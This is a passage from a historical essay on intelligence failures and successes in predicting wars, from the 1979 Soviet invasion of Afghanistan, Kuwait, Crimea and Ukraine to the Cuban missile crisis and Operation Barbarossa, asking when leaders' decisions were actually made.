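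Andropov and Ustinov took the plan to Brezhnev and Gromyko at about noon on 8 December, and Brezhnev agreed to it. The chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected when they told him, and Ustinov overruled him. That evening Ustinov ordered his senior staff to prepare for the operation, telling them that the decision to send troops was certain to come. He evidently thought that something remained to be done, but that it could have only one outcome.

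On 12 December a small group of leaders met, and Konstantin Chernenko, a Politburo member close to Brezhnev, handwrote a resolution titled "Concerning the Situation in 'A'". The signatories ratified the "evaluations and measures" put forward by Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko and left the three to carry them out. The text mentions neither Afghanistan nor troops. Aleksei Kosygin, the prime minister, who had argued in March against intervention, was absent. A few members added their signatures on 25 and 26 December, after the invasion had begun.

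The National Security Archive (2012) regards this meeting as formal approval of a decision made several days earlier, and MacEachin agreed. In Kornienko's account, however, the three ministers went on deliberating into December, and on 10 December Ustinov ordered units to get ready but gave them no concrete task. The final political decision came on the afternoon of the 12th.

It is hard to be sure who is right. Kornienko was not at the meetings and said he reconstructed events afterwards. The date of 8 December depends on the memories of other officials. Andropov's letter is undated, and historians know it only from notes that a former Soviet ambassador took in the Kremlin archive. The released documents are also lopsided: MacEachin noted that more of them concern Moscow's refusals of Afghan requests for troops than any other part of the story. Former Soviet officials have mostly defended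 the invasion as a response to those requests.

Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev arrived near the border on 14 December to take command. He reportedly remarked that Amin had been "removed", then said a few days later that this had not happened. MacEachin took this as a strong sign that Moscow was behind an attempt on Amin's life on 17 December, though others have blamed a Muslim extremist acting alone. If MacEachin was right, Soviet leaders had first hoped to have Amin murdered in a way that looked like someone else's work, then use Soviet troops to restore order. Amin survived and moved to a fortified palace outside the city.

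Ustinov signed the directive to send in the troops on 24 December, and the airlift began within hours. On the evening of 27 December Soviet special forces stormed the palace and killed Amin. By the next day some 30,000 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan or on their way there, and Karmal was announcing a new government.

### Grading the analysts by the calendar

On 28 September, the American intelligence agencies had jointly issued a memorandum on Soviet options, their most thorough attempt at the question. They described two kinds of intervention. Moscow might help the Afghan army with more advisers and perhaps a few battalions, building up to an airborne division or two at most. Or it might take over the war, which would need more than the five divisions stationed near Afghanistan. The agencies thought Soviet leaders would sooner abandon the Afghan communists than accept the consequences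 of taking over the war.

The actual invasion force, of two or three ground divisions and one or two airborne divisions, fell between the two. The analysts had practically ruled out an operation of that size, and no agency dissented. They also left out the unusual activity their colleagues had been watching in the divisions near the border.

By 10 December analysts knew that a second airborne battalion and a motorised rifle battalion had landed at Bagram. The next day senior analysts met to discuss whether the Soviets had "crossed a line" in their intentions. Most thought they had not, and believed the new troops were there to protect Soviet personnel or help evacuate them. A few pointed out that the motorised battalion had brought anti-aircraft guns. The rebels had no aircraft, so the only air force that could threaten Soviet troops was Afghanistan's own.

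The formal alert went out on 19 December, after reports of fuel stocks and bridging equipment near the border crossings. The analysts agreed that more troops would probably arrive soon, and warned that preparations for "a much more substantial reinforcement" might also be under way. They disagreed about the operation's size and purpose. On 22 December the head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, told the White House there was no doubt that a major intervention would begin within 72 hours.

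How well this record compares with Soviet intentions depends on when those intentions came into being.

| If the intention dates from | because that is when | then American analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 17–19 March | the Politburo resolved not to lose Afghanistan and readied forces | failed to recognise it for nine months |
| late November | Andropov and Ustinov settled on invasion | had no intention to find in September, but missed one on 11 December |
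| 8 December | Brezhnev agreed | missed it on 11 December, when it was three days old |
| 12 December | the leaders signed the resolution | were right on 11 December, with a day to spare |
| 24 December | Ustinov signed the directive | gave their alert five days before there was an intention to report |

The earliest and latest dates are the easiest to reject. Soviet leaders considered an invasion in March and turned it down, so dating the decision to then would mistake a plan and a strong feeling for a commitment. The directive of 24 December ordered the army to carry out an operation it had already spent two weeks preparing. Late November is a good date for when Andropov and Ustinov formed their intentions, but Brezhnev, who had apparently settled the matter in March, could still have refused them. The best date for the Soviet state's decision is probably 8 December, because Brezhnev's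 consent was the last one the planners really needed, and Ustinov acted that evening as if he had it.

It would be absurd for the analysts' grade to depend on the date of the decision. The majority at the meeting of 11 December was correct if Kornienko is right about the date and wrong if Westad and MacEachin are. In either case, the analysts had the same evidence, reasoned from it in the same way, and were just as badly prepared for the invasion at Christmas.

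Soviet leaders did not make the whole decision to invade Afghanistan at a single moment, and several writers describe it as gradual. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador quoted by the National Security Archive, wrote that the Russians "slithered towards a military intervention". An extract in openDemocracy's *Russians in Afghanistan* describes them as driven step by step, mostly against their will. These descriptions fit the summer and autumn, when the leaders took several steps that made an invasion easier without choosing to invade. They are less convincing for December, because Brezhnev had a real choice on 8 December, and Andropov and Ustinov had worked hard to get him to decide their way. Still, the commitment did grow in stages. By early September Soviet leaders meant to remove Amin, but they concluded only in the last weeks of the year that they would need an army to do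 it.

### Surer than the Politburo

MacEachin found that the decision to send combat forces was "a work in progress" from March until Christmas, and that the analysts had been more certain about what Soviet leaders would decide than the leaders were themselves. This half of his verdict helps the analysts' defence, because on 28 September nobody in Moscow could have told a spy that the Soviet Union would invade at Christmas.

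The analysts were forecasting how Soviet leaders would weigh the costs of invading Afghanistan, and did not claim to be reporting a decision. Their list of costs was very good, and included a hostile population, a long guerrilla war, damage to détente and anger in the Muslim world. Gromyko had raised several of the same objections in March, and Soviet generals raised others in the autumn. After the invasion, people at the CIA joked that the analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong.

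The joke is a fairly good description of the mistake. The analysts had correctly worked out the case against invading, then assumed it would continue to outweigh the case for it. By December the case against was weaker, because an invasion could not do much more harm to détente. The US Senate was reluctant to ratify the latest arms-control treaty, NATO was about to approve new missiles for Europe, and one Soviet participant at the 1995 conference recalled that détente was by then "for most purposes, already dead".

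The September memorandum contained the beginnings of a better forecast. In its last sentence, the analysts listed circumstances that would make Moscow substantially more willing to undertake a large and lasting intervention. One was the prospect of an anti-Soviet regime. After Amin's conversation with Blood a month later, the KGB began to fear that such a regime would emerge. American officials knew about the conversation but do not seem to have realised how it would look to Moscow. If they had, they could have raised their estimate of the danger in November, before Brezhnev had agreed to anything.

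The other half of MacEachin's verdict is much harder on the analysts. American intelligence had seen every major unit of the invasion force getting ready at some point in the preceding months, and had reported it in the daily publications. MacEachin thought this should have caused serious concern that the Soviets might invade, though he did not think it made an invasion look inevitable. But the analysts had concluded that a large intervention was unlikely, and they interpreted the preparations to fit, explaining a convoy as an exercise and a new battalion as a security measure.

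Analysts had some excuse for calling the Soviet moves "contingency preparations". The same divisions had been active in March, August, September and October, and their ground units had gone back to barracks by early November. Each time, anyone who predicted an invasion would have been wrong, and the phrase accurately described what Ustinov was doing. That excuse no longer held in December, when troops were arriving inside Afghanistan and, by the 15th, two divisions at the border appeared to be at full strength. A minority of analysts, working from the same reports as the rest, concluded that a major invasion was imminent. On 26 December, with the airlift at its height, analysts were still suggesting in the daily reports that any combat would be on a small scale, to help the Afghan regime keep its authority. Soviet troops killed the head of that regime the next evening. By then, indecision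 in Moscow could not explain the analysts' mistake.

Some in the American intelligence agencies thought at the time that the discovery of the motorised battalion on 10 December was the last good chance to sound the alarm. MacEachin thought it possible, though far from certain, that publicity then would have made trouble for the planners, who had hidden their scheme from much of the Politburo. Outsiders still have some hope of changing a decision that leaders have not finished making, even though it may be impossible to report.

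### China's silence in October 1950

Analysts underrated preparations they could see in Afghanistan, whereas in Korea in 1950 American analysts read too much into China's delay in intervening. Grabo's *Strategic Warning* used the Korean case to show how hard it is to predict the timing of an attack. On 3 October China gave the Indian ambassador its warning about the 38th parallel. American and UN troops crossed the parallel, North Korean resistance collapsed, and the troops advanced towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, for more than three weeks without meeting Chinese forces.

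Analysts in Washington reasoned that a government planning to intervene would do so early, while its ally still had territory to defend. The longer China waited, the more confident they became that it had missed its chance. In the week before UN troops first met Chinese forces on 26 October, the US government's warning committee stated that it was increasingly probable that Beijing had decided against open intervention. The Chinese then waited another month before launching their main offensive, which achieved tactical surprise. This second delay puzzled even the analysts who expected the offensive.

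Grabo, writing in the early 1970s, believed that China had probably delayed its entry for military reasons, which would mean it was preparing to fight throughout October. She admitted that she could not prove this, and that nobody could refute someone who argued that Beijing had not irrevocably decided by 3 October or was still negotiating with the Soviet Union and North Korea. On her evidence, the message to the ambassador could have expressed a settled conditional intention, or it could have been a threat from leaders who hoped it would work and had not yet faced the question of what to do if it failed.

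The committee's judgement was poor whether Beijing had already decided to intervene or was still arguing. The committee had no good evidence of a decision against intervention, and inferred one from the fact that nothing had happened yet. But a government will be quiet for a few weeks while it moves its army into position, just as it will while it is still arguing. Assuming that Beijing was undecided would not have been much safer, because the Chinese government had said what would bring it into the war, and UN forces had already done it.

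## What changes when one leader decides alone?

The two men who wanted to invade Afghanistan in December 1979 had to persuade Brezhnev, overrule the chief of the General Staff and collect signatures on a resolution. Each step left evidence for spies to find or for historians to debate later. A ruler who can start a war alone can skip these steps and avoid leaving that evidence.

When one leader decides alone, his intentions are probably harder to discover. Few people know what he means to do, so intelligence services have few people to recruit or overhear. If he gives his orders by word of mouth, there are no minutes to steal. He can change his mind without persuading anyone, as Hitler did when he repeatedly postponed his attack in the west in the winter of 1939–40. He also may not know what he will do until he has to act.

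Iraq under Saddam Hussein, its president from 1979 to 2003, fits this description well. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which questioned his captured officials after the 2003 invasion, found that he ran the country largely by spoken instruction. In the 1980s a high-level directive required officials to write top-secret orders by hand so that no typist would see them. Saddam pondered major decisions for months and shared his thoughts with very few advisers. Even his own officials could lose track of his policy. When he stopped withholding information from UN weapons inspectors, his weapons industry staff did not believe it, and in early 2003 his vice president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, spent three hours convincing them.

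Yet Ramadan also found Saddam predictable, as did others who had worked with him for a long time, and this is the beginning of an argument for the opposite view. A committee's policy comes out of bargaining, so an outsider has to know what each member wants and who is winning. Under a single ruler there is only one mind to study. He has a record of earlier decisions and makes long speeches about his grievances, and no colleague can stop him from acting on them. (This is easier to say than to do. Kent's board had been studying Khrushchev for years and still did not expect him to put missiles in Cuba.)

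### Five weeks before Kuwait

Saddam's army invaded Kuwait early on 2 August 1990. Iraq owed an estimated $80 billion after its eight-year war with Iran, and Kuwait, one of its creditors, was pumping more oil than its agreed quota, which held down the price of Iraq's oil. In *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, Chardell (2023) argued that Saddam sincerely believed the United States and Israel were plotting to destroy his regime, and came to see Kuwait's oil policy as part of the plot. Chardell drew on records that American forces captured in 2003, including transcripts of Saddam's meetings.

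On 27 June, after Kuwait had given contradictory answers about its quota, Saddam met his closest advisers. He said the Kuwaitis did not seem to understand words and "we have to use another language with them." His government drew up two plans. Plan A was to seize two Kuwaiti islands and a strip of territory up to 50 kilometres deep, and Plan B was to take the whole country. Plan A was more likely until late July, when Saddam concluded that holding all of Kuwait would give him more leverage to deter the United States and Israel. Late on 1 August his deputy, Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri, returned from fruitless talks with the Kuwaitis in Jeddah. Saddam immediately met with him, the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, and a handful of others. Just before midnight they decided to remove Kuwait's royal family.

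It is hard to believe the intention began at that meeting, because Iraq already had about 100,000 men near the border and had moved its artillery into position for an attack. More probably, Saddam had decided in late July to invade unless the Jeddah talks produced something, and he confirmed that decision at midnight. That would make it a conditional intention, although nobody can now say what Kuwait could have offered to stop him.

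Participants later made the decision sound much more sudden. Saddam's secretary, Hamed Yousef al-Hummadi, told the FBI in 2004 that it had taken thirty minutes, according to an interview summary in *Saddam Hussein & Top Iraqi Officials FBI Files*, a catalogue page from Paperless Archives, which sells copies of government documents. Saddam listed his reasons to the Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's ruling body, and asked for opinions. Douri objected sarcastically that Kuwait was a country. Aziz spent ten minutes explaining how the rest of the world would respond, but took care not to oppose the idea. Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as Chemical Ali, shouted "Crush them!" The historian Amatzia Baram says in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* that Saddam told his leadership council only four hours before the troops crossed. Saddam had been considering the invasion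 for at least five weeks, so the thirty minutes were the time he took to inform his colleagues.

Saddam attributed the invasion of Kuwait to an insult, according to his FBI interrogator, George Piro, in an interview quoted by Mother Jones (2008). Saddam said that he had sent his foreign minister to settle matters with the emir of Kuwait, who replied with a crude threat about Iraqi women. Piro thought that this "really sealed it for him". The story presents weeks of military planning as a matter of honour. It is also hard to reconcile with Chardell's account of June, in which the emir assured a visiting Iraqi minister that Kuwait would keep to its quota, though Saddam may have meant a different visit.

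In other interview notes, published by The Black Vault, Saddam said that the party leadership and the council "discussed everything". He had just defined a dictatorship as rule by one person without a parliament, council or committee, so he had a reason to exaggerate the council's role. Battle (2009) noted in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* that Piro was often openly sceptical of Saddam's recollections. Saddam's lieutenants also had reputations to protect. Ramadan told the Iraq Survey Group that only he and Aziz had expressed doubts about the invasion in the council, but others at the meeting could not remember them doing so.

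### Who believed Saddam?

Officials in Washington already knew that Iraq might one day invade Kuwait. According to a chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had circulated a scenario for such an invasion in August 1989. In July 1990 they were taking part in a three-week war game about one while the real crisis developed. But in November 1989 the agency had also judged that Iraq was unlikely to take military action against Kuwait, because it wanted to protect its image of moderation. The CIA's director, Robert Gates, later conceded to Congress that American agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions after its war with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know*.

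The DIA's analysts disagreed with one another almost until the invasion. On 19 July 1990, with two Iraqi divisions moving towards the border, the agency's senior officer for the Middle East told his director that this was "not a rehearsal". The next day the agency's digest described the use of significant force as unlikely. On 25 July its analysts estimated that Iraq could occupy all of Kuwait in five days, but thought it was probably only applying pressure. On 27 July the digest reported that tensions were subsiding. The same day, the Middle East officer told Kuwait's ambassador unequivocally that Iraq was going to invade. The agency did not formally warn that an invasion was imminent until 1 August.

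Charles Allen, the CIA's national intelligence officer for warning, had also concluded about a week ahead that Iraq would invade. He told Mitzel (1997), in *When Will We Listen?*, that the Iraqi force was much larger than it needed to be to seize the disputed oilfield. According to a US Department of Defense chronology (1996), intelligence officials warned the Bush administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade. But Bush's advisers relied on the personal judgement of Arab leaders. As late as 31 July, King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt were assuring Washington that Saddam was only blustering.

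Mitzel, a US Air Force officer, thought anyone could have seen the invasion coming without secret intelligence. After reading a small sample of Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press, he concluded that analysts should have considered it nearly certain from 17 July. On that day Saddam publicly accused Kuwait of joining an imperialist and Zionist conspiracy, and recited a proverb meaning that it is better to lose one's neck than one's livelihood. Hummadi remembered him reciting the same proverb to his council when he announced the invasion. Chardell also found that Saddam spoke about Israel in much the same way in private as in public. The speeches were therefore much better evidence than most governments realised.

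But "nearly certain" is too strong. On 17 July Saddam was still leaning towards the smaller plan. He had spent the spring threatening to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and outside observers expected any war to be with Israel. A speaker at a Brookings (2015) discussion, who had spent a week in Baghdad in June 1990, recalled that nobody there had mentioned Kuwait except as a place on the way to the Gulf. Allen, whose forecast was right, told Mitzel that Saddam's speeches were not a defining part of it.

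A listener could also hear a threat from Saddam in person and go away reassured. On 25 July he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that Iraq would have to respond if it were publicly humiliated, but he also agreed to further talks with Kuwait. Glaspie reported the threat accurately, but gave her cable the subject line "Saddam's Message of Friendship to President Bush".

### Crimea

In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych. On 27 February armed men without insignia seized the regional parliament in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula where Russia leased a naval base. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March.

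The evidence about Vladimir Putin's decision is thin, and the most detailed part comes from Putin. In a Russian state television film broadcast a year later, he said he had spent the night of 22–23 February with the heads of his security services, arranging Yanukovych's rescue. As they were leaving, at about seven in the morning, he told four colleagues that they must start work on returning Crimea to Russia. If this is true, five people knew of the decision that morning, and foreign intelligence services had four days to discover it.

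There are reasons to doubt Putin's story that he decided to annex Crimea in one night. The story makes the annexation look like an emergency response to a crisis others had caused. He had already given one false account of the operation, when he denied that the men without insignia were Russian soldiers. The Russian defence ministry's medal for the "return of Crimea" gives a starting date of 20 February, before Yanukovych fled, though its designers may just have wanted a convenient beginning. The speed of the operation suggests that Russian officers had a contingency plan ready, but Putin may still have made the decision in one night.

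Many European governments were surprised by the operation and remained confused after it had begun. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) describes how difficult it was to judge the military situation in Crimea in February and March. Moscow denied any involvement and false information was widespread, so governments needed strong evidence before they would accept what Russia was doing. Many later complained that they had far fewer Russian speakers and Russia experts than at the end of the Cold War. These problems would have hampered them just as much if Putin had decided a year earlier and told his whole cabinet.

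### Ukraine: the plan without the decision

The full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was too big to hide. Current and former officials told The Intercept (2022) in the first weeks of the war that American intelligence first detected large Russian movements towards the border in April 2021. Most of the soldiers later went back to their bases, but some troops and equipment stayed, which would make it quicker to reassemble the force. Large numbers of troops returned to the border in October and November. Pentagon analysts warned that the deployment was much bigger and more expensive than Putin would need for a bluff.

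By then American and British intelligence also knew a good deal about the force's purpose. In early December US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts early in the new year, with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv.

American intelligence agencies were not convinced until February 2022 that Putin had decided to invade Ukraine. William Burns, the director of the CIA, travelled to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn him of the consequences. Burns said the following spring that he had come away troubled, with the impression that Putin was leaning strongly towards war but had not irrevocably decided on it. In classified reports in December and January, the CIA maintained that Putin had not committed himself, even as his army took the logistical steps it would need to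 move. A senior official told The Intercept that Putin was "putting in place pieces for an invasion" while keeping his options open. On 18 February, President Biden announced that he believed Putin had made the decision and that the attack would come within days.

Accounts give different impressions of when Putin decided to invade. The officials who spoke to The Intercept put his final decision just before the attack, and the article suggests that this could explain why the Russian army was so badly prepared. But the poor preparation is not strong evidence of a late decision, because Putin also hid his plans from much of his government, and an army that doesn't know it is going to war will be unready however early its leader decided. *‘Something Was Badly Wrong’*, an oral history reposted by cynews.cc, describes signs going back nearly a year, including intelligence about the Kremlin's plans,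 and says it became steadily clearer that Putin was determined to invade. The Intercept also acknowledges that he may have decided earlier than the CIA concluded.

How to interpret the CIA's reports that Putin was undecided depends on how the agency got its information, which the officials refused to reveal. If it was reading Putin's own communications, the reports were evidence about his state of mind. Several former officials thought it more likely that American agencies were intercepting the communications of other people in the Russian government and armed forces, more and more of whom had to be told as Putin issued orders. In that case, "he has not decided" meant only that no final order had yet reached anyone the Americans were monitoring. Putin might have decided a few days or several months before they learned of it.

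Putin may also have had a conditional intention for most of the winter. In December Russia published draft treaties under which NATO would stop expanding and pull its forces back from eastern Europe, and he may have meant to invade unless he got something similar. But the demands were so large that he can hardly have expected the West to accept them, and he may have wanted only a pretext. A writer on the Kennan Institute's blog cautioned after the invasion that outsiders know very little about how the Kremlin makes strategic decisions, and that many of their assumptions may be wrong. On the public evidence, Putin had a plan by the autumn of 2021 and had probably decided to use it by the middle of February 2022, but the evidence doesn't support more exact dates.

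Very few Russians knew about the invasion in advance. The journalist Farida Rustamova, whose reporting appears in UnHerd's *The inside story on Putin's decision to invade*, named the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, and the leaders of the counterintelligence service as among those who did. She found that almost everyone else in the Russian elite was surprised and disbelieving. Andrey Kortunov, who sat on a panel of foreign-policy advisers to the Kremlin, said a week into the war that he was shocked, because he had long thought a military operation was implausible. Three days before the invasion, Putin assembled his Security Council on television to endorse recognition of two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. His foreign intelligence chief stumbled so badly over what he was supposed to support that Putin told him to speak plainly.

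Several European governments heard the American warnings but did not believe them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March that his services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also had to decide how far to trust the warnings. Intelligence agencies gave him dates on which the invasion would definitely begin, but 16, 19 and 22 February all passed without one, Ukrainska Pravda recounted. It is not clear whether the agencies were wrong or Putin kept postponing. Zelensky chose to conceal Ukraine's military preparations, so his public calm is weak evidence of what he expected.

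### Knowing the man and counting the tanks

Before both of the large invasions, people who knew the ruler predicted less accurately than people who watched his army. Mubarak and King Hussein had dealt with Saddam for years, and Kortunov advised Putin's government. Allen and the Pentagon's analysts expected an invasion because the force was too large for any smaller purpose. This counts against the view that a single ruler is easy to study.

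The sceptics mostly studied the ruler's interests as they themselves saw them. James Baker, the US secretary of state in 1990, wrote that nobody had believed Saddam would attack because "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen it. French intelligence made a similar calculation about Ukraine and was right about how much a war would harm Russia. Neither calculation was much use as a forecast, because a ruler who frightens his advisers may never hear how much harm a war is likely to do him. Saddam's presidential secretary compared him to a computer, which makes good decisions only if it receives reliable information. American officials told The Intercept that Putin had expected a much easier war. To predict what such a ruler will do, an analyst has to work out what his advisers have told him.

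American analysts made the same mistake about the Politburo in 1979, so the mistake isn't limited to one-man rule. But the Politburo at least included people who could make trouble for the planners. Aziz spent ten minutes, by Hummadi's account, going through the drawbacks of invading Kuwait, and then went along with it because he knew Saddam would throw him out if he didn't. An outside analyst could have predicted all of Aziz's objections and still wrongly expected them to affect the decision.

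Secrecy seems to have depended more on the size of the operation than on the number of people who chose it. Very few people knew of any of the three decisions, but only the seizure of Crimea stayed hidden until it started, since Russia already had forces on the peninsula and needed to move relatively few more. An invasion force of 100,000 men needs orders and fuel, which are harder to hide. Saddam's late switch from Plan A to Plan B shows how quickly one man can change his mind. A spy who had stolen Plan A just before the switch would have had the wrong plan, but Kuwait needed warning of either one.

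The idea that a ruler may not know his own intention is harder to test, because only he could confirm it. Both Saddam and Putin had reasons to describe their decisions as sudden, since a man provoked by an insult or a coup looks less guilty than one who has been planning for months. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, one of Saddam's former ministers, gave the Iraq Survey Group a more believable account. He thought Saddam could be emotional at the point of decision even after long reflection, and pointed to how abruptly Saddam ordered the invasion of Kuwait after so much planning. Huwaysh was not in power at the time, but he had less to gain from this account than Saddam did from his own.

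American intelligence agencies warned of the invasion of Ukraine without knowing whether Putin had decided on it. Their analysts had the plan and could see the army, and they reported that they didn't know his decision. Policymakers found it harder to act with that uncertainty. For several critical weeks in the autumn, according to The Intercept, senior members of the Biden administration were deeply split over how to respond, and the administration was reluctant to increase arms shipments to Ukraine quickly. The indecision ended in February, when the agencies issued specific warnings that an invasion was imminent. By then the administration could do little except make the intelligence public. Weapons delivered in November would have been useful to Ukraine whether or not Putin had decided to invade.

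## How often had the decision already been made when intelligence missed it?

The attackers of the Falklands, Afghanistan and Kuwait all decided late enough to give analysts some excuse for being surprised. American analysts did not have that excuse over Cuba in 1962. Soviet leaders approved sending nuclear missiles to the island in May, and the first had probably arrived a few days before 19 September, when the US intelligence agencies agreed that Moscow was unlikely to base them there.

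### The missiles in Cuba

Fidel Castro's government in Cuba had survived an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected another. The Soviet Union was also badly behind in the arms race. It had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but more than 500 with shorter ranges. Moving some of those to Cuba could double or triple the number of warheads that could reach American targets. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the scholarship, ranked increasing that number and defending Cuba as Khrushchev's two strongest motives for the deployment.

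The best early account of how Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba comes from Garthoff (1988), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Garthoff had worked on the crisis at the State Department and later talked to Soviet participants. They told him Khrushchev raised the idea in late April or early May 1962 with Anastas Mikoyan, a senior colleague, and then with a few others. Mikoyan objected that Castro would never accept the risk and that the Americans would spot the missiles. Khrushchev proposed to settle both points by sending the commander of his missile forces, Marshal Biryuzov, to ask Castro and inspect the ground.

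On 21 May Khrushchev put the plan to the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called. The notes of the meeting, in the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962), describe a plan to station nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly and "then declare it". The Presidium met again three days later. Ivanov (1962), the General Staff's head of operations, recorded in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* that every member spoke and that they approved the plan "entirely and unanimously", subject to Castro's agreement. The intention was therefore conditional, but Castro soon agreed. Biryuzov travelled to Cuba at the end of May with a delegation of agricultural experts, and the Presidium heard his report on 10 June.

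Garthoff's informants were wrong that the full Presidium learned of the decision only after Khrushchev's small group had made it. The notes taken in the room show that the whole body discussed it twice in May, and they are better evidence than memories a quarter of a century old. Garthoff's account is more useful on secrecy. Couriers carried every message about the missiles by hand, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, knew nothing until President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October. In September Dobrynin had assured three senior Americans, including the president's brother, that Cuba was getting only defensive weapons, and a spy in his embassy could have confirmed that he believed it.

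### An estimate four months out of date

In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies reasoned that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political advantage and was arming it to deter an American attack on Castro. They thought an offensive base might provoke the intervention Moscow wanted to prevent. The Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Longer-range missiles would give them a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require far greater risks than Moscow had ever accepted.

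In the body of the estimate, the analysts went further and wrote that the Soviets were "probably still uncertain about their future military program for Cuba" and probably meant to test American and Latin American reactions as they went along. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review for the agency's director, quoted this passage among the key findings. Officials usually offer a rival's indecision as an excuse after they have been surprised, but here the analysts asserted it beforehand, and it was false. By Lehman's account, the ship *Omsk* had brought the first large pieces of missile equipment on 7 or 8 September, a second ship had followed on the 15th, and trucks had begun moving the cargo inland at night.

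In January 1962, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an earlier estimate, analysts had also called Soviet missile, submarine or air bases in the Caribbean unlikely "for some time to come", because the risks outweighed the benefits. On Garthoff's dates, Khrushchev had not yet suggested the missiles to anyone, so there was no intention to find. In September analysts gave much the same answer for much the same reason. By then at least eighteen men had been in the room when Khrushchev presented his plan, but nobody in Washington had noticed that the question had changed from a mystery to a secret.

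Sherman Kent, whose board produced the September estimate, acknowledged that the Soviets had made their decision months before his staff started drafting, but argued that his staff had no evidence of it. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight reports, from more than a thousand, that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have prompted a reassessment, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Lacking direct evidence, his board considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how strongly Americans felt about Castro, and concluded that Moscow would not risk deploying missiles. Kent considered Khrushchev's decision a dramatic mistake, and did not think any estimating process could be expected to foresee one. He found some vindication in the outcome, because his board had judged the American mood correctly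 and Khrushchev had misjudged it.

He was right that the evidence was poor. In the CIA's files, Lehman found 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba before 1962. Every one was false or mistook something else for missile activity, so anyone would have needed a good reason to believe another. The only trace Lehman found of Soviet planning before the ships sailed was an intercepted personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had once worked at a missile test range. It dates from 11 April, before Khrushchev is known to have proposed the missiles to anyone, so it may have had nothing to do with them.

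Other parts of Kent's defence now look weaker. He described the decision as the temporary victory of an "aberrant faction" in the Soviet leadership, but the Presidium had voted for it unanimously. The reassuring pattern of Soviet caution was also out of date. Lehman pointed out that in the summer of 1962, while Indonesia was close to war with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Soviet crews took submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The risk was still much smaller than in Cuba.

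In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in the CIA's journal, Smith (2007) accepted that the analysts had asked the right question, but argued that they went wrong by not testing their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. Smith thought they had imagined a Soviet leader who reasoned like a Western one. Khrushchev believed he could avoid the danger because the Americans would not dare to attack once the missiles were working, a possibility the analysts apparently never considered. Smith suggested that if they had examined their assumption, Washington might have told Moscow plainly how it felt about Castro, though he was not sure this would have changed Khrushchev's mind.

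Smith makes the analysts' error sound easier to correct than it was. Writing an assumption down does not show that it is false, and Kent's board had no good way to find out what Khrushchev thought about American opinion. But John McCone, the CIA's director, did reach the right answer at the time. He could not see why Moscow was paying for such extensive air defences in Cuba, and on 10 August he warned colleagues that medium-range missiles might follow. On 10 September, while on holiday in France, he cabled that the defences might be there to keep such missiles secret while the Soviets installed them. After receiving the estimate's conclusions, he replied that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get an offensive base because of the strong bargaining position it would gain.

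McCone had no source in the Presidium. He worked from the same shipments as everyone else and asked what they were for. One correct hunch doesn't show that his method was reliable, and nobody would remember his cables if he had been wrong. But Lehman later found that two groups of anti-aircraft missile sites did surround the areas chosen for the ballistic missiles.

A more alarming estimate might not have changed much. On 10 September senior officials, nervous about losing a U-2 spy plane, had approved a cautious set of flights that kept away from known anti-aircraft sites. Lehman calculated that a camera could have captured missile equipment near San Cristóbal from about 17 September. A U-2 first photographed it on 14 October, so an alarmed government might have found it up to four weeks earlier. But Lehman found no record of anyone citing the estimate as a reason not to fly, and Kent doubted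 that a revised version in early October would have spurred anyone to act.

### Three attacks with months of notice

Hitler told his commanders on 31 July 1940 that there would have to be a showdown with the Soviet Union the following spring. Rossi (1949), in *The Russo-German Alliance*, dated the decision later, between the end of November and the end of December. By either date, Hitler had decided about six months or more before he attacked. His *Operation Barbarossa* directive (1940), dated 18 December, ordered his forces to be ready to crush Soviet Russia in a quick campaign, even before the war with England was over. In further instructions from the directive, which prosecutors read to the International Military Tribunal (1945) at Nuremberg, he told commanders to complete the lengthier preparations by 15 May 1941 and to take great care that nobody recognised the intention to attack.

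The same directive, in the German Historical Institute's *Führer’s Directive* (1940), states that no date had been set for carrying it out. Hitler also wanted his commanders to word their own orders as precautions in case Russia changed its attitude to Germany. Anyone who stole only those orders might therefore have concluded that Germany had just a contingency plan.

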